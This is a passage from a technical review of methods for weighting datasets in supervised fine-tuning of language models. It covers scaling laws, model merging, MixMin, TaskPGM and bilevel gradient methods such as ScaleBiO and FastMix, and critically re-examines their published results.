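Deleting the transfer term changes the weights by less than 0.01 percentage points. In the baseline run, the 1.32 million tokens of maths and code count as only $0.1948 \times 1{,}320{,}000^{0.5288} \approx 336$ extra tokens of instructions, compared with the 660,000 already there. Likewise, the other datasets add the equivalent of 22 tokens to maths and 198 to code. If these numbers are right, the method fits three separate power laws with practically no interaction between the datasets.

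The numbers may use a different unit, however. The paper defines sizes in tokens, but with tokens the three curves predict losses of 1.68, 1.92 and 1.81 in the baseline run, with maths the highest. In the published tests of the same model, maths has the lowest loss. If one unit means one trial sample of 660,000 tokens, all three curves give almost exactly 2.24. That would make sense if Li and colleagues fitted all three to a single overall measurement from the shared baseline, and they do plot the fitted curves against overall perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better). But then the transfer term would not measure what it is meant to in the derivation, because the overall result already includes the effect of each dataset on the others.

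| | Sizes in tokens | Sizes in trial samples |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer in the baseline run, in tokens | 336 / 22 / 198 | 185,000 / 36,000 / 117,000 |
| Best weights at 5M tokens | 41 / 26 / 33% | 41 / 27 / 32% |
| Best weights at 20M tokens | 41 / 26 / 34% | 42 / 26 / 32% |
| Best weights at 200M tokens | 40 / 26 / 34% | 42 / 25 / 33% |

The values in each cell are for instructions, maths and code, in that order, recalculated from the published parameters and rounded. The transfer in the right-hand column is substantial, but removing it changes the weights at 20 million tokens by only about one point. The transfer is also poorly determined, because the five instruction runs fit equally well with any $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1 if $k_i$ changes to compensate. Across that range, the transfer to instructions at 20 million tokens could be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.5 trial samples.

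For this model and these three datasets, the law predicts that most mixtures would do nearly as well as the best one, whichever unit is used. At 20 million tokens, equal weights give a predicted total loss less than 0.05% above the minimum, and even a mixture with 75% maths comes within 1% of it.

### Why the best weights change with the budget

If all the exponents are equal, the budget cancels out of the simplified condition above, so the best weights are the same at every budget. Otherwise, the dataset with the largest exponent stops helping soonest and loses share as the budget grows. For example, if two invented datasets have $C=1$, no transfer, and exponents of 0.6 and 0.2, the first should get 73% of a budget of one unit of data, but 42% of a budget of 100 units.

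Transfer can have the opposite effect. Since $\alpha_i$ is below 1, transferred data grows more slowly than the budget, so a dataset that benefits a lot from the others needs less of its own data in a short run but a larger share in a long one. When sizes are measured in trial samples, this effect is just strong enough to raise the instruction weight as the budget grows from 5 to 200 million tokens, even though instructions have the largest exponent.

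Li and colleagues observe that their estimated weights level off at larger budgets. The weights for Llama 3.2 3B barely change because its three exponents are so similar. Li and colleagues attribute the leveling off to the diminishing returns of a power law, which do keep any one dataset from making up the whole mixture early on. But diminishing returns alone don't make weights level off, since the two invented datasets also have them and the first dataset's share keeps shrinking indefinitely.

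Whether a law lets the best mixture change with scale depends on where the mixture enters the formula. Chen and colleagues describe two versions of a pretraining law. In the additive version, the mixture changes only the floor of the loss, so one mixture is best at every scale. In the joint version, the mixture also changes how much the model gains from more data or parameters, so the best mixture can depend on scale. Li and colleagues' formula is closer to the joint version, since the weights are inside the power law.

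*AutoScale* (2024), a pretraining method, uses the same dependence without fitting the exponents. It finds the best amount of each dataset at two small budgets, calculates the factor by which each amount grew, and applies those factors repeatedly until it reaches the target budget. In the invented example, the second dataset grows 2.5-fold whenever the first doubles, so the factors are constant. Li and colleagues object that repeated scaling can magnify small differences into extreme weights. Errors in the two starting mixtures would compound in the same way.

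Some evidence from fine-tuning does not rely on a power law. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, describe an experiment by Jung and Jung (2026), who trained on every subset of five instruction tasks at four budgets and found that the best number of tasks rose with the budget. Siboni and Rostami point out that the number of tasks itself may not matter, since the average effect of adding a task could change with the budget.

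### Tests against a grid

Li and colleagues tested their weights on the same three kinds of data, using four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and budgets of 5, 20 and 200 million tokens. For comparison, they trained each model at each budget on a grid of 21 mixtures, covering every combination in which each kind of data has a weight of at least 12.5% and all weights are multiples of 12.5%. Averaged over the 12 combinations of model and budget, the calculated weights gave a perplexity 0.66% higher than the best grid mixture did. In two of the 12, their perplexity was slightly lower.

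The abstract describes the 0.66% as a gap in the loss on each dataset, but that number matches the figures for overall perplexity. The average gap on individual datasets is about 1.9%. This comparison is stricter because each dataset's best result usually comes from a mixture that gives it most of the tokens, and no single mixture can do that for all three.

A gap of 0.66% shows that the method avoids bad mixtures, but not that it beats a simple rule such as equal weights. Equal weights might have come just as close if the real differences between mixtures are as small as the fitted law predicts, and the published table of overall results compares the method only with the best grid point. The average gap also grows with the budget, from 0.27% at 5 million tokens to 0.65% at 20 million and 1.08% at 200 million. Some loss of accuracy is unsurprising because the largest budget is about 100 times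 the size of the baseline trial, but predicting far beyond the trial runs is the main reason to use a scaling law.

### Tests on Tülu 3 and Orca

In a more practical test, Li and colleagues reweighted existing SFT collections. They divided Tülu 3 into six skills and compared their own weights with the original proportions and with two equal weightings, one by number of tokens and the other by number of examples. The table shows the average score on six benchmarks, with validation perplexity in brackets.

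| Model | Original | Equal tokens | Equal examples | Calculated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.1 (2.162) | 49.1 (2.817) | 47.7 (2.773) | 50.4 (2.150) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.1 (2.127) | 63.6 (2.244) | 60.2 (2.212) | 63.8 (2.080) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64.4 (2.165) | 67.6 (2.246) | 68.5 (2.244) | 68.0 (2.133) |

The calculated weights beat the original ones on all three models, by 0.3, 2.7 and 3.6 points. They differ from the best alternative for each model by +0.3, +0.2 and −0.5 points, which is small enough to be noise. A difference of 0.3 in the average is equivalent to three more correct answers on HumanEval, the 164-problem coding benchmark in the set. On the two larger models, giving every skill the same number of tokens gave most of the improvement over the original weights without any trial runs.

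Much of that improvement probably comes from using less maths. In the 70B experiment, maths made up 58% of the tokens in the original mixture and 13% in the new one. Precise instruction following rose from 2% to 16%, and since the total stayed fixed, the model had to see those examples repeatedly. The formula counts a repeated token as if it were new. Li and colleagues suspect overfitting, because both Llama models scored lower on instruction following than with the original weights.

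*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) offers a possible remedy from pretraining, a scaling law that accounts for overfitting. It fits one power law to the training loss and another to the gap between training and test loss. The gap widens as data is repeated, so the predicted test loss can fall and then rise again. In the formula of Li and colleagues, the predicted loss can only fall as a dataset's own share grows, at least while transfer is small.

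The Tülu 3 results also show that validation loss tracks benchmark scores only loosely. The calculated weights had the lowest perplexity every time, as intended. But for Qwen2.5 32B, the original mixture had lower perplexity than either equal weighting and scored 3 to 4 points worse. On Orca, which Li and colleagues divided by data source, lower perplexity no longer went with higher scores. For Llama 3.1 70B, the calculated weights had the lowest perplexity of the four mixtures but averaged 54.8 on the benchmarks, while the original weights had the highest perplexity and averaged 57.2. Li and colleagues attribute this to validation data that did not resemble the benchmarks, and recommend dividing a collection by skill so that a suitable validation set is easier to build.

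### Transfer can be negative, and its source matters

The formula pools all the other datasets into one number, $N-N_i$, so moving a million tokens from maths to code leaves the predicted loss on instructions unchanged. Transfer in the formula is also never negative, so other data can take up room in the budget but cannot otherwise raise the predicted loss.

Siboni and Rostami found that both assumptions fail. They generated eight types of task from one set of neuroscience papers and fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples divided equally among some of the types. They tested each model on a type it had not trained on. With Qwen3-32B, replacing an average type with definitions raised accuracy on multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts, by 5.3 percentage points. Adding multi-hop questions to a mixture lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points. Replacing an average type with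 critiques of research methods lowered multi-hop accuracy by 9.7 points. An automatic rule scored answers by their similarity to generated reference answers. The effects might also be smaller if the model trained on the type being tested. Even so, a single non-negative transfer term per dataset could not represent this pattern.

A scaling law can account for transfer between datasets by giving every pair its own coefficient, positive or negative. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) does this for pretraining, with coefficients for how much each kind of text speeds up or slows down learning on each target task. On all three tasks and at both model sizes tested, the mixture the law rated best did better than the one it rated worst. This supports the signs of the coefficients, although beating the worst-rated mixture is a weak test. The trial runs of Li and colleagues might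 already be enough to fit a similar law for fine-tuning, since it would need roughly $K$ transfer coefficients for each dataset's validation loss, and each of the $1+4K$ runs measures all of those losses.

*DomainPilot* (Zhang, 2026), the only scaling-law method from 2026 that targets SFT mixtures directly, is simpler still. It fits a power law to the loss on each dataset during a single training run and gives more weight to datasets with a high loss floor, slow progress or a lot of loss still to remove. This avoids trial runs, but the model sees more of every dataset as training proceeds, so a dataset's own effect cannot be separated from transfer using these curves. Zhang plans a second stage that would vary the weights to measure interactions, but has not yet run it.

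On a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the new weights raised scores on four benchmarks by 1.8 to 3.8 points over a hand-tuned mixture. The fitted curves only weakly explain this gain. They account for only 18% to 64% of the variation in loss, and for four of the five datasets the published size of the power-law term is below $10^{-10}$. A term that small would make the curve flat whatever its exponent, even though the exponent helps set the new weight. A flat curve could not account for 64% of the variation, so the published values are probably misprinted or use an unstated scale.

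Power laws may be less reliable for fine-tuning than for pretraining. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) collects reports of post-training curves that break or reverse direction, and of training methods whose ranking changes between small and large models.

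## Estimating a mixture from models trained on one dataset each

Fitting a performance model or a scaling law takes several training runs per dataset, or more than 50 runs for 17 datasets. Training one model on each dataset and using those models to estimate how a model trained on any mixture would perform would take only 17 runs, plus one for each dataset added later. Researchers call the single-dataset models experts. Some methods average the experts' parameters, some average their predictions, and one compares the experts in pairs.

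### Averaging the parameters

Model merging combines several fine-tuned copies of one model by arithmetic on their parameters. If $\theta_0$ is the starting model and $\theta_i$ is the expert trained on dataset $i$, the merged model for a mixture $w$ is

$$\theta_{\mathrm{merge}}(w) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i(\theta_i - \theta_0).$$

Here the merged model stands in for a model trained on the mixture, though developers usually merge models to combine several skills in one. The developer scores merged models for many values of $w$, picks the best $w$, and trains a model on that mixture. Merging takes almost no compute, so once the $K$ models are trained, most of the compute for the search goes to evaluation. As with small proxy models, the merged models' scores only need to put the mixtures in the same order as the scores of models trained on them.

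To see why this might work, let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on dataset $i$ at $\theta_0$, and let $\eta$ be the learning rate. One step of gradient descent on dataset $i$ gives $\theta_0 - \eta g_i$, and averaging the experts gives $\theta_0 - \eta\sum_i w_i g_i$. One step on the mixture gives exactly the same result, because the gradient of a weighted sum of losses is the weighted sum of their gradients. From the second step onwards the runs are at different points, so their gradients differ. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MergeMix*, approximate both results after $T$ steps. The terms in $\eta T$ still match, and subtracting the mixture-trained model from the merged one leaves

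$$\frac{(\eta T)^2}{2}\sum_i w_i\,(H_i - \bar H)(g_i - \bar g),$$

where $H_i$ is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes its curvature), and $\bar H$ and $\bar g$ are averages over the datasets with weights $w$. The gap is small if the datasets have similar curvature or similar gradients, and it grows with the square of the distance trained.

The approximation therefore needs a shared starting point and short training, and Wang and colleagues also keep the learning rate constant. It also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas developers normally use Adam or a variant, which rescales each parameter's update by the typical size of its gradient. With Adam, the approximation can fail from the first step, in which every parameter moves by about the same amount. If two datasets have gradients of $+3$ and $-1$ for some parameter, their experts move it equally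 far in opposite directions, so the average change is zero. A run on the equal mixture has a gradient of $+1$ and moves the parameter a full step.

Small datasets cause another problem, because training an expert on one for the full budget repeats the same examples many times and the expert overfits. If the final mixture would take only 1% of its examples from that dataset, multiplying the expert's parameter change by 0.01 shrinks the overfitted change but doesn't reproduce the change that one short pass would have made.

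A different argument covers long training. Berasi, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Merging Unlocks Simple and Scalable Multimodal Data Mixture Optimization*, assume that each expert reaches the minimum of its own loss and that each loss is roughly quadratic around that minimum. The best parameters for the mixture are then

$$\theta^*(w) = \Big(\sum_j w_j H_j\Big)^{-1}\sum_i w_i H_i\theta_i,$$

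which reduces to the merged model when all the Hessians are equal. If they aren't, merging can recommend the wrong weights. Take a model with one parameter and two datasets, where the first loss is lowest at 0, the second is lowest at 1, and the second has nine times the curvature. Training on an equal mixture ends at 0.9, but the merged model is at 0.5. Suppose 0.9 is also the value that scores best on the benchmark. Merging would then recommend 90% of the second dataset, although the equal mixture is the right choice.

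Berasi and colleagues checked their assumptions on models that handle images and text. The loss was convex around two experts along five random directions, and models trained on mixtures of the two datasets lay close to the line between the experts. Neither result shows that the curvatures are equal. In the one-parameter example, every model lies on the line, yet merging still gives the wrong mixture.

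### How well merged models rank mixtures

The table compares merged models with models trained directly on the same mixtures. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, while rank correlation compares only their order.

| Setting | Datasets available | Mixtures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 7 per target task | 120 per task | 0.78 (Pearson) |
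| Japanese and English SFT | 6 | 57 | 0.57 (Pearson) |
| SFT on images and text | 2 to 4 | 7 to 21 | 0.57 to 0.78 (rank) |
| Mid-training | 4 | 12 | 0.92 (rank) |

The first two rows come from *Merge to Mix* (Tao, Vinken and colleagues, 2025), which addresses the simpler question of which datasets to include. The method averages the experts for each possible subset of the datasets, with equal weights, and picks the subset whose merged model does best on the target task. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct for the language experiment and tested eight Japanese skills and English understanding. Measures of similarity between the datasets and the target task predicted the results much less well than the merged models did, with correlations no stronger than 0.3.

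Training on the chosen subset raised average accuracy on the language tasks from about 42% with all six datasets to 49% (averages recalculated from the task scores, because the printed average for all datasets does not match them). But the merged and retrained models have identical scores on six of the nine tasks, which is what happens when the chosen subset holds only one dataset and there is nothing to merge. Those six tasks account for nearly all the gain, so the language result mostly supports testing each expert on the target task and only weakly supports merging.

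The image results are better evidence. The two scores differ on all eight tasks, so the method was choosing real combinations, and average accuracy rose from 47% with all datasets to 52%. The merged models reached 59%. On four of the tasks, any fine-tuning on the other datasets lowered accuracy, but merged models lost less. Tao and colleagues leave the reason open. Merged models may lose less because they move a shorter distance from the starting weights. A run on five pooled datasets takes about as many steps as training five experts, while the merged model moves only by the average of the experts' changes.

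To test mixture weights, Berasi and colleagues sorted 23 datasets into four categories (general image questions, reading text in images, counting, and charts) and trained two models, InternVL and Qwen, each with 2 billion parameters, on 100,000 examples per run. The choice of weights could greatly affect the score on a single target benchmark. With all four categories, the mixture chosen by merging for OK-VQA (questions about images that require outside knowledge) raised InternVL's score from 25.2% with equal weights to 32.2%, the best of the 20 mixtures tried. But merging could also choose weights that did worse than equal ones. With three categories, the mixture it produced for counting gave Qwen 52.7%, against 58.0% with equal weights.

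Choosing a better mixture could add little to the average score over 14 benchmarks. The chosen mixtures scored between 0.3 points below and 0.5 points above equal weights, and even the best mixture in each grid was at most 0.7 points ahead. Merging did save training runs, since a regression for the Qwen model needed 15 or 16 trained mixtures to rank new ones as well as merging did with three or four experts.

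Shorter expert runs save more compute, but runs that are too short give poor predictions. Experts trained on 50,000 examples predicted the 100,000-example results about as well as full-length experts, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.75 for the two models. With experts trained on 10,000 examples, the correlations were only 0.28 and 0.40. The small-step argument alone does not explain this drop, because it is most accurate for short runs. The short runs may have been too noisy, or the useful differences between datasets may only appear later in training.

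Wang and colleagues report the highest correlation, which they found for mid-training. In this stage, between pretraining and fine-tuning, developers train a model on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts. Wang and colleagues trained four experts for 5 billion tokens each, one each on maths, code, instruction data and web text. They scored 40 merged models, fitted boosted trees to the scores, searched for the best weights and used those weights to train a model on 200 billion tokens. Its average score was 58.4, compared with 57.9 for weights their data team had tuned by hand, 58.1 for a version of RegMix and 54.2 for proportional weighting. The weights also beat the hand-tuned ones on a model with twice as many parameters.

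Merging therefore roughly matched careful hand-tuning, and Wang and colleagues estimate that it reduced the amount of training by a factor of 100. They compare the 20 billion tokens used to train the experts with ten full-length trial runs. Shorter trial runs on mixtures would make the difference much smaller. Ai2's rule requires 15 runs for four datasets, which at 5 billion tokens per run would take 75 billion tokens, about four times as many as the experts. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) uses almost the same procedure for pretraining. It ranks merged models across benchmarks and fits boosted trees to the average rank.

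### MixMin and the averaging of predictions

Instead of averaging parameters, Thudi, Rovers and colleagues (2025), in *MixMin*, average the probabilities that the experts assign to each answer. Let $p_i(y\mid x)$ be the probability that expert $i$ gives to answer $y$ for input $x$. MixMin chooses the weights that minimize

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\,p_i(y_j\mid x_j)$$

over $n$ examples of the target task. This function is convex in $w$, because the inner sum is linear and the negative logarithm is convex. Each expert processes the target examples once. After that the search uses only stored numbers. It starts from equal weights and repeatedly multiplies each one by $e^{-\eta\,\partial_i}$, where $\partial_i$ is the slope of the function with respect to $w_i$, then rescales them to sum to one.

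The theorem behind MixMin gives conditions under which these are also the best weights for training. The loss must be cross-entropy (the usual language-model loss) or squared error, the sources must share one distribution of inputs, and the model must be flexible enough to represent the best predictor for every mixture. The best predictor for a mixture is then the weighted average of the best predictors for its sources. If training on any mixture gets within $\varepsilon$ of the ideal predictor, training with these weights gives a target loss at most $2C\varepsilon$ above that of the best weights, where $C$ bounds how quickly the target loss can change with the predictions.

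Instruction datasets do not share an input distribution. A maths set consists of maths prompts and a safety set mostly of dangerous requests. The proof in *MixMin* includes the general formula, in which the weight on each source's predictor depends on the input:

$$\frac{w_i\,p_i(x)}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j(x)}.$$

Suppose a mixture is 10% maths data and 90% safety data, and a type of prompt is 1,000 times as common in the maths set as in the safety set. The ideal model trained on this mixture would give the maths predictor a weight of 99% on that prompt. MixMin's average would give it 10%, and so would greatly underestimate how well a model trained on the mixture answers maths questions.

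Thudi and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the question and answer as one sequence, which leaves no separate input. A developer could do the same with instruction data, but would have to train the experts on the prompts, which SFT normally masks. The weights would then partly reflect which datasets help predict the target's questions, even if those datasets do little to help predict its answers. The theorem also assumes a flexible model trained to the optimum, whereas mixture weights matter in fine-tuning largely because training stops well short of that point.

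The published tests cover pretraining and chemistry. Thudi and colleagues mixed seven kinds of text to lower the loss on four target tasks. The loss fell by 1% to 5% for a model with 410 million parameters, and training all the experts took 0.15% of the compute of the final run. Using up to 100 times as much compute on experts for a smaller model brought no significant improvement. The theory doesn't fully explain this success, because in several cases the average of the experts predicted far worse than a model retrained with the same weights. That would not happen if the experts were close to ideal.

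MixMin also requires the objective to be a loss. A merged model can generate answers and be scored on a benchmark, so merging can directly optimize the behaviour the developer cares about.

### TaskPGM and pairwise scores

TaskPGM does not try to imitate a mixture-trained model. Chanda, Sureka and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Mixtures from Task Affinities*, train an expert on each task and measure how alike every pair of experts is. They collect the results in a matrix $S$, and choose the weights that maximize

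$$E(w) = \beta\sum_i w_i\sum_j S_{ij} \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}\,w_i w_j.$$

The first term rewards putting weight on tasks that resemble many others. The second penalizes putting a lot of weight on several tasks that resemble each other, so near-duplicates split the weight between them.

The ratio $\beta/\lambda$ sets the balance between favouring typical tasks and penalising overlap between tasks. In an invented example with three tasks, two have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.2 to the third, and each has a similarity of 1 to itself. At a ratio of 0, only the penalty counts, and the weights are 27%, 27% and 47%. At a ratio of one third, the weights are equal. At 2, the ratio Chanda and colleagues used in their main comparison, the first two tasks get 50% each and the third gets nothing. With $n$ tasks, the formula gives equal weights at a ratio of $1/n$, so a ratio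 of 2 heavily favours typical tasks in a pool of several hundred.

One of the two similarity measures, pointwise mutual information (PMI), compares the probability that one task's expert assigns to another task's correct answers with the probability that the other task's own expert assigns to them, and averages the logarithms of the ratios in both directions. The other is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between the experts' predictions. JSD is low when two experts agree, but the published formulas use it as a similarity without reversing it. Taken literally, the formulas favor unusual tasks and penalize combining dissimilar ones, which is the opposite of the stated aims. Both measures are zero for a task paired with itself, so the similarity matrix needs a correction to make the problem convex, and that correction pulls the weights towards equality.

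Chanda and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B and Llama-2-7B on 25,000 and 50,000 examples from a pool of 309 tasks. The clearest gain was on precise instruction following, where Qwen2-7B trained on 50,000 examples scored 47.0% with the JSD version, 34.3% with equal weights and 37.4% with random examples. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, Llama-2-7B trained on 25,000 examples scored 41.0% with the PMI version, 35.0% with equal weights and 34.5% with the JSD version, so the choice of measure matters. Many of the other leads are smaller than the published error. On difficult science questions, for example, Qwen2-7B scored 33.4% with PMI and 33.1% with equal weights, with an error of 1.4 points.

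The objective depends only on how the tasks relate to each other, not on benchmark scores or any measure of data quality. The weights are therefore the same whether a developer wants a coding model or a safe chatbot. Adding ten more translation datasets to the pool will make translation look more representative.

### Effects that appear only in joint training

Each expert is trained on one dataset, so it provides no direct evidence of how that dataset behaves alongside another. Merging and MixMin rely on an averaging rule instead, and TaskPGM uses a score for each pair of datasets. TaskPGM's score averages the two directions, so it could not represent the pattern Siboni and Rostami found, in which one task helps another and is harmed by it. The score also has no term for the joint effect of three datasets.

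*Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) reports a case where averaging parameters fails for this reason. Some models can either reason at length before answering or answer at once, depending on the prompt. If one expert trains only on long reasoning and another only on immediate answers, neither has to learn when to switch. When one expert had a much larger merging weight, the merged model answered in that expert's style whatever the prompt asked for. Experts that had each trained on a 70/30 mixture of the two kinds of response kept the distinction better.

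The same could happen with safety data. An expert trained only on refusals has seen no examples of harmless questions being answered, so it may refuse those too. A developer who merges it with a helpful expert could then wrongly conclude that more safety data makes a model refuse too much, when training on both sets together would have taught the model which requests to refuse. Developers cannot detect this error from the experts alone, so those who use experts to choose weights should also train on a few real mixtures, including one close to the recommended weights.

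## Learning weights from gradients

Gradient methods train a model on the mixture, rather than one model per dataset, and adjust the weights during training. At each adjustment, they estimate for each dataset whether adding a little more of it would lower the loss on a validation set, a sample of the kind of answers the developer wants. The whole search can take about as much compute as one or two trial runs.

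### The effect of one training step

Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on dataset $i$. One step of gradient descent on the mixture, with learning rate $\eta$, gives

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\sum_j w_j g_j.$$

Raising $w_i$ by a small amount $\delta$ therefore moves the new parameters by $-\eta\delta g_i$. If the objective $J$ is a validation loss, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial J(\theta')}{\partial w_i} = -\eta\,\langle \nabla J(\theta'),\, g_i\rangle.$$

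The inner product multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. If it is positive, training on dataset $i$ also lowers the validation loss, so the dataset should get more weight, and if it is negative, less. The same quantity for a single training example is a common influence score, and some bandit methods use it as a reward.

A plain gradient step on the weights could make one of them negative or change their total. The multiplicative update that MixMin uses avoids both problems:

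$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\,e^{\rho a_i}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{\rho a_j}}, \qquad a_i = \langle \nabla J(\theta'),\, g_i\rangle,$$

where $\rho$ sets how fast the weights change. The table works through two updates with $\rho = 1$ and invented inner products.

| | General | Maths | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| First inner product | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Multiplier | 1.22 | 1.82 | 0.74 |
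| Weight after first update | 32% | 48% | 20% |
| Second inner product | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Multiplier | 1.35 | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| Weight after second update | 36% | 44% | 20% |

By the second update the model has learned some of the maths, so more maths data helps less and the weight on general instructions rises. Safety data now helps too, but its weight hardly changes because weight updates depend only on the differences between the three inner products.

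DoGE (Fan, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2024), a pretraining method, uses these inner products directly. *Task-Adaptive Pretrained Language Models via Clustered Importance Sampling* (Grangier, Fan and colleagues, 2024) used DoGE to weight clusters of web text for models specialising in medicine, programming questions or encyclopedia articles. The weighted text produced better specialist models than unweighted text did, but importance sampling, which doesn't use gradients, did better still. It gives each cluster the share it has in a small sample of the target text. The comparison was uneven because DoGE takes a lot of compute with many clusters, so it was run with only 64, while importance sampling used about 260,000.

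### What one step misses

The derivative above is exact for one step, but the developer cares about the model at the end of training. Tan, Wu and colleagues (2026) observed in *FastMix*, a gradient method discussed below, that some datasets were vital early in training while others mattered most only after a long time. A method that calculates effects only one step ahead cannot account for these later changes.

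Full bilevel optimization differentiates through the whole of training. If training on the mixture reaches a minimum, the derivative has a closed form, which Ivanova and Ablin (2023), in *A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization*, give as

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i} = -\big\langle \nabla J,\; H^{-1} g_i\big\rangle, \qquad H = \sum_j w_j H_j.$$

The new part is the inverse of $H$, the Hessian of the mixture's loss, and it can change which dataset looks best. Suppose a model with two parameters has reached the minimum for an equal mixture of three datasets. Their gradients there are $(3,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-3,-1)$, which cancel, and the validation gradient is $(1,1)$. The one-step inner products are 3, 1 and −4, so the first dataset looks best. Now suppose $H = \mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$, which means the loss curves 100 times as sharply along the first parameter as along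 the second. The full calculation gives 0.03, 1 and −1.03, so the second dataset looks far better. Extra weight on the first dataset pushes the model harder at first, but the loss rises so steeply in that direction that the minimum moves less than it would with extra weight on the second.

A model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with about $5\times10^{19}$ entries. Some methods avoid storing the matrix by computing only its products with vectors, but even this takes a lot of memory. In *ScaleBiO*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried one such method, SOBA, on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and it ran out of memory on all of them.

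### Replacing the Hessian with a second model

ScaleBiO avoids second derivatives by turning the inner problem into a penalty. It trains two copies of the model, $\theta$ and $\varphi$, to solve

$$\min_{w,\theta}\; J(\theta) + \gamma\Big[\sum_i w_i L_i(\theta) - \min_{\varphi}\sum_i w_i L_i(\varphi)\Big].$$

The copy $\varphi$ trains on the mixture alone, while $\theta$ trains on both the mixture and the validation set. The bracketed term measures how much worse $\theta$ fits the mixture than the best possible model does. As $\gamma$ grows, the penalty forces $\theta$ towards a model that could have come from training on the mixture alone, as the original problem requires.

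The derivative with respect to a weight is now just a difference between two losses:

$$\gamma\,\big(L_i(\theta) - L_i(\varphi)\big).$$

A dataset gains weight if learning from the validation set has also made the model better at that dataset. Training the second copy replaces inverting the Hessian, because for large $\gamma$ the two copies differ by $\theta - \varphi \approx -\frac{1}{\gamma}H^{-1}\nabla J$. Multiplying this vector by $g_i$ gives the loss difference, and multiplying by $\gamma$ then recovers the full derivative.

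In practice, Pan and colleagues update both copies and the weights at every step, with $\gamma$ set to 10 in small tests and 100 in large ones. They save memory by updating only a random block of parameters at a time, which let them run the method on a 32-billion-parameter model using eight GPUs. Their proof that the method converges assumes that the training loss is strongly convex, or bowl-shaped with a single minimum, which is not true for language models.

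### Tests with planted sources

Pan and colleagues first tested ScaleBiO on problems where they knew roughly what the weights should be, using GPT-2 (124 million parameters). In one test, the training data was 1,000 ordinary instruction examples and 9,000 whose answers they replaced with a full stop. ScaleBiO gave the corrupted set almost no weight. In another, the validation set was 60% Chinese and 40% English, and ScaleBiO started from equal amounts of each language and moved the weights close to 60/40. In a third, the validation set held only GPT-4 answers, and ScaleBiO raised the weight of a small set of GPT-4 answers over a larger set of weaker answers to the same kinds of instruction.

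The larger test used 18 sources. Nine were good English instruction or conversation sets, and nine were versions of one instruction set (Alpaca) in other languages, which Pan and colleagues deliberately included as irrelevant data. The validation set imitated MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 English conversations that another model scores from 0 to 10. Pan and colleagues then trained each model on 10,000 examples sampled according to the learned weights. RHO-LOSS, the strongest baseline, picks examples by their excess loss.

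| Model | Equal weights | RHO-LOSS | ScaleBiO | Largest learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6.11 | 6.89 | 7.12 | WildChat 71%, Airoboros 15% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 6.66 | 7.34 | 7.76 | SlimOrca 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.31 | 7.38 | 7.51 | Alpaca in Portuguese 20%, Korean 18%, Italian 8% |

ScaleBiO had the highest score every time, but its weights for Gemma are strange. The three sources with the largest weights had all been deliberately added as irrelevant data, and together they made up 46% of the mixture. Equal weights would have given irrelevant sources 50%, so ScaleBiO removed little of this data, if any, yet Gemma improved the most. We can't tell from the benchmark score whether the translated sets were useful to Gemma after all, or whether the weights were wrong and something else raised the score.

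The gain in maths also seems too large to come from the weights alone. Pan and colleagues drew 20,000 examples from ten sources. With learned weights, Qwen-2-7B scored 74.1% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, compared with 65.0% with equal weights. But the three largest learned weights were 13.2%, 12.5% and 10.2%, close to the 10% that each source gets under equal weighting. With weights like these, about 93% of the examples must come from the same sources in both mixtures. It would be surprising if changing the source of the other 7% added nine points. The baselines were also allowed to use the validation examples, so the runs may have differed in other ways.

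Qiu, Khanduri and Liu (2026), in *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization*, split a preference collection from Anthropic into two source datasets, one of chosen answers and one of rejected answers, which served as the low-quality data. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model with the ordinary SFT loss. The validation set contained only chosen answers, so a good method should shift weight to the chosen dataset. Their own method treats fine-tuning as a black box. It changes one weight at a time, fine-tunes the model again, and estimates the derivative from the change in the parameters. With $k$ datasets, each round of updates requires $k+1$ fine-tuned models, which is practical for two datasets but takes a lot of compute for 17.

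The training loss fell about as far as it did with three methods that can differentiate the training procedure. This is evidence that the optimization works, but the loss curve does not show how much weight the rejected answers kept. That weight would be more useful to know, because the rejected and chosen answers respond to the same prompts and share much of their style, so they should be harder to tell apart than real answers and full stops.

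### FastMix and the cost of the search

FastMix returns to the one-step derivative and makes it usable with little compute. The loss is hard to differentiate with respect to a sampling probability, since raising the probability from 20% to 21% usually leaves the next batch unchanged. Tan and colleagues therefore sample every dataset equally often and multiply each dataset's loss by its weight, so that the total loss depends smoothly on the weights. This adds some noise to the gradients. Grangier and colleagues point out that sampling by weight gives less variable gradients, because the run rarely uses examples from data with very low weight.

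The algorithm trains one proxy model for a fixed number of steps, updates the mixture weights once with the one-step derivative, and repeats. Its objective is the validation loss plus a tenth of the training loss, to reduce overfitting to a small validation set, and a small penalty on uneven weights. The developer then trains the large model using the final mixture weights.

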